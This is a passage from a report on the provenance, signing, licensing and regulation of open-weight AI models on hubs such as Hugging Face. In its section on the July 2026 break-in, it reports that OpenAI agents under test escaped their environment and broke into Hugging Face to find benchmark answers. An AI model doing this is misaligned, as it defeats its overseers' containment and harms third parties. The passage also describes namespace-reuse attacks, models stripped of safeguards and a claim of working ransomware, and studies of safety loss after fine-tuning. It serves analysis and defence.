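Publishers can sign with company certificates, ordinary keys or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, they don't have to guard a key for years. The publisher logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that login. The publisher signs the manifest and discards the key. The signature goes into a public log called Rekor, which makes signing easier to audit, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The user has to trust Sigstore and the login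 provider instead of a long-lived key. Someone who broke into the publisher's account could sign as the publisher, but would leave an entry in the log.

The user must also know whose signature to expect. For Granite models up to version 4.2, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and for IBM's own login service. From version 5.0, users must instead check for a certificate from the company DigiCert and compare three fingerprints with those on IBM's site. The comparison is needed because DigiCert certifies many organisations, so its certificate alone wouldn't identify IBM. Taking the expected identity from a repository's own card gives no protection, since an impersonator could put any identity there.

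### Who signs models

IBM signs every Granite 4.0 model on Hugging Face, though it still calls model signing experimental. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It illustrates the "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA applies the signature just before publication, so the badge shows that NVIDIA released this copy but provides no assurance from Meta.

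OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google and its partners have built the standard into NGC and into Google's hub, Kaggle. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, says only that the two hubs "are actively adopting" it.

Nobody seems to have published what share of models on public hubs carry a signature in 2026. A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and checking is probably rarer than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that publishers do sign, but that whoever runs the model still has to set up the check manually. Some tools, including one that Red Hat distributes to companies, block a model from starting unless it has a valid signature.

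### What Hugging Face records

Every change to a Hugging Face repository is saved as a commit in the version-control system Git. Git controls who may upload but accepts any name as the author of a change. Hugging Face therefore lets users sign commits with their own keys, as its *Signing commits with GPG* page explains. The site marks a commit "Verified" if the signature matches a key that the user has added to their account. This links the commit to an account but does not prove who owns the account.

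Such signatures have been difficult to check outside the website. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated forum discussion, the company replied that it did not publish users' keys, so Git on a user's own computer could not confirm some commits that the site showed as verified. This may have changed since.

The site also marks some organisations as verified, which could help users tell EleutherAI from the impostor EleuterAI. The mark applies to the account and doesn't cover the claims on its model cards.

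Pinning is probably the most useful protection for an ordinary user. Git gives each commit an identifier computed from its contents and history, and a user can tell the download software to fetch only that commit, so later changes by the owner don't affect the download. Pinning can't show that the chosen version was good, and the user still relies on the hub to send the right files.

### Names that change hands

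Without pinning, software usually fetches a model by account name and model name, and these can pass to somebody else. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could at the time register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under the old name.

The problem is harder to notice when the original owner has transferred the model. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the stranger's model.

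Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and in thousands of open-source projects. They registered names from both catalogues, uploaded test models and gained access to the machines that ran them. They later removed the harmful code. They showed that the attack worked, but do not report any criminal use of it.

They notified Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained. They recommend pinning a commit, keeping a copy in storage the user controls, and searching existing code for names that a stranger could claim.

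Pinning works well here because a stranger's repository would not contain the pinned commit, so the download would fail. That is inconvenient but much safer than running the wrong model. A "Verified" commit would not help, since the new owner of the name could add a new key. An independent signature would help if the user's software required it to match the original publisher's identity.

### The break-in of July 2026

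Pinned commits and displayed hashes both depend on the hub. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which it had been testing on a hacking benchmark with their usual refusals reduced. The models had escaped the test environment and gone looking for the benchmark's answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications), and said that the company had checked its own software packages and found them clean. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark, and the break-in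 affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

The evidence is fairly good, because Hugging Face had outside forensic help and recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but the finding rests on the company's own records. The agents also had more access than the five datasets suggest. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they reached an internal database and some source-code repositories, and obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped.

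Users could have checked some of this themselves. The recovered actions ran from 9 to 13 July. Someone who had saved a model's hashes before 9 July could download the model again and compare. A hash looked up on the site afterwards would be weaker evidence, because an intruder able to replace a file might also replace the displayed hash. A user could check IBM's signature on a signed Granite model even without an earlier download. Anyone who first downloaded an unsigned model after the break-in would have had to find somebody else's older copy or trust Hugging Face.

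An outside organisation could fill this gap by keeping a dated public list of hashes. At 32 bytes per hash and ten files per repository, a list covering all 3.2 million model repositories would take up about a gigabyte, plus the file names.

### Signed records of how a model was made

Publishers can also sign statements about a model's history, the simplest of which is an AI bill of materials. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, such a document covers hardware, data processing and governance as well as the model's components. Signing one takes almost no work and is possible for a model of any size, but the user has to trust the signer that every entry is true. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check on it.

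A chain of signed records, one for each step, is more informative. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chain could be:

- Alibaba signs the hash of its weights.
- bartowski signs a record of the conversion, with the hash of Alibaba's weights as the input, the converter's version, and the hash of the 16-bit file as the output.
- bartowski signs a record of the quantisation, with the hashes of the 16-bit and calibration files, the recipe, the rounding setting and the hash of the final file.

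Each step's output hash must equal the next step's input hash, so nobody can swap a file between steps unnoticed. Formats for such records, in-toto and SLSA, already exist for ordinary software. Sharif proposes extending the chain from the training data to each answer a model gives, but this is one person's draft, not an agreed standard.

A user needs to trust the signer only for steps that nobody can repeat. Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced four-bit quantised files for models of up to 4 billion parameters and an eight-bit file for one of 7 billion. People run models of these sizes at home, and most of the work in checking them is downloading the original and quantising it again. Merging should be about as easy to check, since it is simple arithmetic. Fine-tuning is much harder to check because small rounding differences build up over many training steps. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification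 for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says there is still no efficient way to bind signed statements about training data to the models that developers derive from it.

### Evaluations in attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in protected memory and sign a statement of what they ran. For a safety test, the statement could include the score and the hashes of the weights, the questions and the testing program. A reader could then confirm that the score came from those weights, which was in doubt with Reflection 70B.

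The reader has to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the processor's key, and the people who wrote the testing program. As with the hub's verified scores, the developer may have trained on the questions, or run the test many times and published only the best result. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer would have when testing on its own hardware, so a test on a cloud company's computers would be more convincing.

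The method can handle models of useful size. A 2025 prototype, *Attestable Audits*, ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model in protected hardware. Recent NVIDIA data-centre chips also have a protected mode that slows large models only slightly, so such tests seem affordable. But a redistributor who quantises the model still has to pay for a new test.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that particular weights came from a particular training run. In one approach, proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints along with the data used between them. A checker picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random, repeats the training for each and sees whether the result is close to the next saved checkpoint. If the developer faked a share f of the intervals, k checks catch at least one fake with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With f at 10%, 29 checks give a 95% chance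 of catching one.

Because of rounding, the checker has to accept a close match instead of an exact one, and researchers have used that allowance to forge convincing records. Storage is also a problem, since 100 checkpoints of a 40-billion-parameter model at sixteen bits per weight take up 8 terabytes. The original experiments in 2021 used small image classifiers.

A developer can also provide a cryptographic proof that every training calculation was correct, so that nobody has to repeat the training. A checker can verify the proof quickly, without seeing the training data or trusting the developer's hardware, but producing it is extremely slow. In 2024 a system called Kaizen needed up to 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving 1,000 steps for a model as large as flint would take over a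 century. Later systems may be much faster, but they would have to be many thousands of times faster than Kaizen before an ordinary redistributor could use one for a fine-tune.

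## Who is answerable: hub rules, licences and law

Few redistributors can prove how they made a model, so users mostly have to trust their account. If that account is false, four parties might be answerable: the developer of the original weights, the redistributor, the hub and the deployer (the organisation that uses the model). Each of them has usually promised less than a user might expect.

### The original developer

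Developers who use Apache 2.0 or MIT, two of the most common open licences, supply their work "as is", without a warranty. RecursiveSI has promised nothing about Unsloth's quantised copy, whatever it says about flint.

Developers also can't recall an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face's terms also require uploaders of public repositories to give every user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found that clause in the 5 May 2026 version.

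The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

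These duties cover later versions that the provider makes itself. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, but says "different considerations apply" when somebody else modifies it. Alibaba's duties therefore extend to its own quantised versions of Qwen models, but apparently not to bartowski's.

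### What licences require of a redistributor

A redistributor's obligations come mainly from the parent's licence. MIT has one condition, that every copy include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 has more, which AkitaOnRails lists in discussing Rio 3.5. Anyone who distributes a derivative must:

- give recipients a copy of the licence;
- mark the files they changed;
- keep the original copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices;
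- pass on the credits in the NOTICE file, if the original has one.

Neither licence requires a redistributor to name the parent on the model card or fill in the lineage field. They protect only notices that already exist, and the licence audit described earlier found that most model repositories have none.

Apache's rule on keeping notices also covers only "source form", which the licence defines as the form people prefer for making changes. Full-precision weights probably qualify, because people fine-tune them. A quantised GGUF file looks more like "object form", the result of a mechanical transformation. If so, someone who publishes only the GGUF file must still supply the licence and any NOTICE credits but may drop the other notices. The licence was written in 2004 with software in mind, and no court seems to have considered how this distinction applies to weights.

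Some developers write their own licences with naming rules. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires redistributors to display "Built with Llama", include a copyright notice and put "Llama" at the start of a derivative's name. The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, including distilled models that contain none of Meta's weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 adds one condition to the MIT licence, requiring any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in its interface.

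Naming rules in licences can make labels more informative. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires the names of derived models to start with "Llama", as NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-VL-8B-V1 does. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B descends from Qwen and DeepSeek models whose licences have no naming rule, and its name mentions neither. Developers don't always comply with naming rules. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Llama 3.1 but put its own name first, and Meta does not seem to have objected publicly.

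### An Apache model re-released under MIT

Suppose a redistributor merges two Apache-licensed models, A and B, and labels the result MIT, as IplanRio did with Rio 3.5. The published weights are 0.6A + 0.4B.

The Apache licence lets people license their own changes on other terms if they meet its conditions for the original work. If the redistributor had trained a LoRA adapter and published it separately, MIT could cover that file. In a merge, every weight comes partly from A and partly from B, so MIT alone couldn't cover any of the files. As AkitaOnRails argues, the MIT label may cover whatever the redistributor added, but it can't remove the parent models' licence terms.

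Someone who trusts the wrong label will keep the redistributor's notice and omit those of the original developers. They also won't know about Apache's patent clause, which gives users a licence to contributors' relevant patents and withdraws it from anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, a difference that would matter to a company planning to sell a product based on the model.

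The redistributor could fix all this in a few minutes by adding the Apache text and any existing notices, stating that the weights are a merge, and naming A and B. DeepSeek did part of this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It labelled the model MIT but explained on the card that the model derives from a Qwen model originally released under Apache 2.0.

### Who can enforce a licence

Usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence, which for Rio 3.5 means Alibaba and Nex-AGI. A user who relied on the model card can't sue over a missing notice.

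In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that ignoring an open-source licence's attribution conditions can be copyright infringement, not only breach of contract. An infringement claim makes it easier to get a court order stopping distribution.

Sending the hub a takedown notice is cheaper than suing. The uploader can answer with a counter-notification, after which the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. In March 2023 Meta used a takedown notice to make GitHub remove a repository that helped people download leaked LLaMA weights. No court seems to have ruled on a claim that someone removed copyright notices from a model, and publicity settled the disputes over Rio and Llama3-V.

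A court ruling on such a claim would first have to decide whether copyright protects weights at all. US copyright requires a human author and some creativity, but a training program sets the weights, not a person. Developers could reply that they chose the data, the design and the training settings, and that the law defines a computer program broadly, as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer. But copyright doesn't cover methods, and effort alone doesn't earn protection. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory, however much work had gone into compiling them. Whether copyright protects an original model's weights remains an open question. The case for protecting a quantised copy separately is weaker still, because a program makes nearly all the choices.

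The EU also has a database right, which protects investment rather than creativity. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent on creating data, as opposed to collecting it, doesn't count. Training creates weights, so money spent on training may not count either. UK law may be more favourable to developers claiming rights in weights because it protects some computer-generated works without a human author.

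If copyright doesn't protect weights, a licence is at most a contract, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "accept" to download Llama from Meta has probably agreed, but someone who gets an unlabelled copy from a redistributor has not, so Meta would have little basis for enforcing the licence against that person.

Trademark law doesn't depend on copyright, and OpenAI could use it against an account that put OpenAI's name on a fake. It is much less useful against a redistributor who hides a model's source. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had copied a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it as its own. The US Supreme Court held that this was not a false statement of the goods' "origin" under federal trademark law, because the company had produced the videotapes it sold. If weights have no copyright, someone who renames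 another developer's model could make a similar argument.

### When a redistributor becomes a provider under EU law

Someone who republishes an unchanged model under a new name probably doesn't become its provider under the AI Act. The European Commission explains that a provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The redistributor hasn't developed the model or had it developed. Placing a model on the market also means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, which excludes most hobbyists and perhaps most copies.

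The Act is stricter about high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that puts its name on such a system takes over the provider's duties even if it changed nothing, but this rule covers only complete systems, not models.

The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission says these modifiers have to document only their changes and the new training data.

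Qwen2.5-7B shows how high this threshold is. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. With 7.6 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (7.6 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.2 × 10²³,

and a third of it is about 2.7 × 10²³.

| Modification of Qwen2.5-7B | Approximate operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with one other model (three operations per weight) | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 12 trillion times |
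| Quantisation (10,000 operations per weight, plus a calibration text of 300,000 tokens) | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 60 million times |
| Fine-tuning on 12.2 million tokens, the size of Qwable-v1's training set | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 490,000 times |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²³ | At the threshold |

Merging and quantisation involve no training, so the training compute counted for either may be zero. A merge does, however, bring in a second parent model that someone else trained. If the Commission counted the compute used to train that parent, merging two models trained with equal compute would exceed the threshold, which would be an odd result for such a simple step.

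Composer 2 is a rare case that seems to exceed the threshold. Cursor said that a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model went into the base, Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much as the base did, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor would then count as the provider of any version it places on the EU market.

A series of modifications could also add up to more than a third without making anyone a provider, if the test compares each model only with its immediate parent. CodeLlama's further training used 500 billion tokens, 25% of the 2 trillion used for Llama 2. Llemma then added another 200 billion, 8% of CodeLlama's total. Together the two steps come to 35% of Llama 2's tokens, but each is well below a third of its parent's. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is too small to meet the Commission's usual definition of a general-purpose model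 (over 10²³ operations), so this example only illustrates the arithmetic.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power went into the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, the lower figure equals about 730 billion tokens of training, still far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses.

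Since the Commission published its guidelines, the Act has been amended by the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU's AI Office still gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, and it sent providers its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

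The one-third test still seems to apply, but it comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding. The Commission could change it without a new law, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. For now, the people who make most of the quantised copies and merges on hubs have no duties as providers, so the Act does little to make them say where their models came from.

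### What Hugging Face requires and promises

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) make uploaders responsible for what they post. Uploaders promise that they have the right to post the content and that it isn't misleading, and they may not remove references to a standard licence. Hugging Face can remove any content it finds concerning. The company has since revised the terms, so the current wording may differ.

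These rules would cover a falsely named parent model, a copied model card and a missing licence. But uploaders agree to them with Hugging Face, and other users can't necessarily enforce them. Hugging Face provides content without a warranty and limits its own liability for free services to $50, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence.

A separate content policy, dated April 2025, prohibits cryptomining and offering rewards for likes, according to an excerpt archived by ConductAtlas. Another ConductAtlas excerpt, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, covers intellectual property infringement. The fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency broke these rules. Uploaders can leave the lineage field blank without breaking them, because the model card itself is optional.

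Hugging Face also has a rule against impersonation, but has applied it unevenly. A co-founder cited it when removing a model that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping's singing voice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. The rule against misleading content may be more useful when someone poses as another developer rather than imitating a person's voice.

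Anyone can report a repository from its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the form offers four reasons (an ethical issue, a legal issue, not working, and other), and submitting it opens a public discussion. The discussion can warn other users, as complaints did for fable-traces and Reflection 70B. But it also alerts the uploader, who may delete the evidence, so anyone reporting a false lineage should first save the files and their hashes.

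Hugging Face can then remove the content, suspend the account or "unrank" the repository, a milder step listed in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute-settlement body.

A model removed from one hub can still circulate on others. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model hub Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Its users copied the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A copy may be under a different account from the original, which makes it harder to find out who made the model.

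### Other hubs

GitHub, which hosts code and some models, prohibits impersonation and the infringement of copyright and trademarks in its acceptable-use rules. This gives a developer a clearer basis for complaint, but GitHub doesn't check a model's ancestry either.

ModelScope, the main Chinese hub, belongs to Alibaba, which also develops Qwen. Chinese law requires online services to verify the identity of people who publish on them, so ModelScope should know who its uploaders are even if the public doesn't. That would make it easier to hold a dishonest uploader responsible, but it would also take away every other uploader's anonymity.

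Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own library, where Ollama, rather than uploaders, names the main entries. In early 2025, one of these names was misleading. The command to run "deepseek-r1" downloaded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B instead of R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. The library page explained this, but many people who typed the command probably thought they were running R1.

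### Models stripped of safeguards

Some uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards, its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the news site Transformer in November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" that July. All three terms refer to models with their safeguards removed. That is about 0.2% of the models on the hub. The count depends on uploaders' own tags, so it misses models whose uploaders removed the safeguards without saying so.

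Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards may help with all three, but its uploader may not have designed it for any of them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the model GLM-5.3 with "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber" in its name. The same uploader, Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the hub, which users could access after accepting conditions on a form. Another account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said the model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

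The company seems to have acted on an openly stated purpose, which is easy to check. But an uploader could probably get round a rule based on stated purpose by renaming the model. If Hugging Face banned everything tagged "uncensored", uploaders would have a strong reason to drop the tag, and users would lose a useful warning. A rule against hiding the removal of safeguards would fit better with the existing ban on misleading content. To enforce it, the hub would have to test how models behave as well as read their tags.

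### A hub's duties as a host in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The law also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads, so Hugging Face doesn't have to compare every new model's weights with those of its declared parent.

A host must provide an easy way to report illegal content and tell the person who reported it what it decided. A sufficiently precise report counts as giving the host knowledge of the content, so a host that ignores one can lose its protection from liability. Hosts must also give uploaders reasons for removing their content and apply their own terms carefully and objectively. Platforms that show content to the public must handle complaints and cooperate with dispute-settlement bodies, unless they are small companies.

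These duties help against impersonators, malware and infringing copies. A false lineage entry is harder to deal with, because misstating a model's parent isn't necessarily illegal. The false statement might infringe a copyright or trademark, or break consumer law if a business made it to sell something. Otherwise, a complainant has to rely on the hub's rule against misleading content and its duty to apply that rule fairly.

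The strictest duties, including regular risk assessments, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, so it seems to be well below that threshold, although the law also counts visitors without accounts.

Regulators have so far paid more attention to harmful images than to provenance. In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the hub and got fake nude pictures from seven without having to bypass any safeguards. This drew scrutiny in the EU and UK, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

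### NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the two were still separate companies in early December. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI and let it harm rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

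In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the hub will stay open to every model developer and won't require NVIDIA's chips. Huang also calls NVIDIA the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. NVIDIA would therefore have a conflict of interest, since it would own the site that ranks its competitors' models and decides complaints about them. It could also be a party to a lineage dispute, because many of its models descend from Qwen. Huang's promises cover access and choice of hardware but not ranking, moderation or complaints about NVIDIA's own models.

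Other model developers already own hubs, including Alibaba with ModelScope and Google with Kaggle, but Hugging Face is much larger than its rivals, and developers treat it as neutral ground. NVIDIA could also improve the hub, since it already signs the models in its own catalogue and Huang promises to help with safety and model evaluation. An independent body to hear complaints about NVIDIA's models and a public log of removals would address much of the concern. NVIDIA does not seem to have offered either.

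### The deployer

If a renamed model causes harm, the deployer is often the only party the victim can identify. The uploader may be anonymous and in another country, and the developer and hub have both disclaimed liability.

New EU product liability rules will make some deployers clearly responsible. They treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the maker is liable for defects that injure people, damage their property or destroy their data. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. A company that sells an assistant based on a free model from an unknown uploader could therefore have to pay compensation for a flaw somebody else introduced and have nobody to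 recover the money from.

This gives commercial deployers a good reason to investigate a model before using it. They can also demand more than the hub does, such as a list of every parent model and a promise from the supplier to cover losses if the list is wrong.

### Procurement rules based on origin

In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, though this is not yet law. They called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

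Such a rule would need a definition of a Chinese model. It could look only at the publisher, follow the weights back to their source, or also count models trained on text from a Chinese model. The choice makes a large difference:

| Model | By publisher | By weights | By weights and training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as Alibaba released it | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Qwen, quantised and republished by a US company | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
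| NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, derived from Qwen through DeepSeek | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| A Nemotron model with NVIDIA's own weights, trained partly on text from Qwen | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

A rule based on the publisher would be easy to apply, but an American company could easily avoid it by uploading a Chinese model under its own name. A rule based on where the weights came from would affect many American products. More than half of the Nemotron models in the behavioural study by Chang and colleagues are documented as having Qwen weights. NVIDIA disclosed this, but other publishers may not disclose the origin of their weights, and most repositories on Hugging Face have no lineage field.

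Contractors could use weight comparisons to find most ordinary fine-tunes and quantised copies, but not models that a developer has pruned and then distilled. They also could not compare the weights of a closed product such as Composer 2, even though the two chairs named its maker among the companies using Chinese models.

A contractor that falsely certified a model's origin could be liable under the US False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. The law covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies, so a contractor couldn't safely ignore obvious signs of a Chinese parent model. An honest contractor misled by a supplier would probably not be liable, and the government might never learn that the model was Chinese.

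Chang and colleagues argue that a publisher's country is a poor measure of risk because it stands in for several things, such as who hosts a model and what its weights contain. The country does affect which courts have jurisdiction and whom a buyer can hold responsible. The researchers suggest matching the evidence to the risk and requiring suppliers to provide a bill of materials backed by technical checks. Their companies, Cisco and VAIL, may profit from such a requirement, but the argument is sound.

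A model's origin may still be worth considering. A foreign government could order a developer to plant a backdoor, and a buyer can't test for every possible trigger. For a sensitive system, avoiding developers under that government's control may be a reasonable precaution. But a backdoor is in the weights and may survive fine-tuning by an American company, so the precaution makes sense only if it also covers models derived from those developers' weights. A government buyer would then have to require contractors to disclose every model theirs was derived from and provide files it can check, including for models sold under an American name.

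## What safety testing is worth after a model is changed

Even a complete and accurate list of a model's ancestors wouldn't show that the model is safe, because each change may have altered how it behaves. Some uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards (thousands of models on Hugging Face are tagged this way). The harder cases are ordinary derivatives whose makers meant no harm but never checked whether the model was still safe.

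### What a safety report describes

Safety assurance means the tests, documents and commitments that people offer as grounds for thinking a model safe enough for a use. The tests are usually the main part, and every test score depends on three things:

score = f(weights, setting, test).

A model's safety test score depends on its weights and on the setting it is tested in, which includes the system prompt, the chat template, the software that runs the model and any filters around it. A derivative has different weights and often a different setting, so the parent's score is only an estimate of the derivative's. But the derivative may still have the parent's name and a copy of its model card, and users may assume that the parent's test results apply to it too.

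Changing a setting in the software that runs a model can alter its safety test results. While a model writes, the software keeps a working memory of the conversation, which some programs compress to save space. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests of several models on 320 harmful requests. DeepSeek-7B normally refused 51.9% of them, but refused 49.7% when its working memory was stored at four bits per number and 16.6% at two bits. Llama 3.1-8B normally refused 65.3%, and refused 65.0% at four bits, 76.6% at three and 34.7% at two. This compression doesn't change the model's weights, so a hash check of them would not detect it.

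Some models also have more than one mode. Qwen3 can run with reasoning switched on or off, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the two because safety can change with the mode.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites that paper and three others as showing that 100 harmless examples can do severe damage. Later studies confirm the damage but show that it is far from universal.

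Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on popular, harmless conversation data and tested the 235 resulting versions on eleven categories of safety hazard. The effect on safety depended heavily on the parent model. Llama 3 was fairly stable, Qwen2.5 became slightly safer, Gemma's safety fell the most, and Mistral's results varied the most. Another 96 versions, fine-tuned on programming data, were about as safe as the matching conversational ones. Safety sometimes fell sharply in one category, such as requests involving child abuse, without this being visible in the overall score.

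Fine-tuning with LoRA or a similar adapter method generally did less harm than methods that leave the weights unchanged and train a block of artificial input to put before the user's prompt. This is mildly reassuring about public hubs, because LoRA accounted for 48,007 of the 49,982 adapter configurations that Taraghi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face.

A more recent experiment found almost no damage. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on a cleaned public set of ordinary instructions. An AI judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). After fine-tuning, the average scores on three tests were between 1.00 and 1.69, which the researchers describe as close to where the models started. On one test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 1.01 to 1.13.

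The choice of models could explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In the newer one, Wang and colleagues tested three models, all from the Llama and Qwen families, which also held up well in the larger study. They did not test Gemma or Mistral. A user can't assume that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model safe, but the parent model's family seems to give some idea of the risk.

A small difference between one safety score before fine-tuning and one after is also weak evidence of a change, because it may be noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made from two base models. Safety scores differed, often substantially, when the researchers changed only the random seed used in training or the amount of randomness in the model's answers.

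The damage can also be hard to notice in normal use. According to *DataShield* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless data still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but had become more likely to comply. *SPQR* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generators, where harmful output returned after harmless fine-tuning while picture quality stayed the same or improved. Checking only how well the new version worked would have missed the problem.

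### Quantisation

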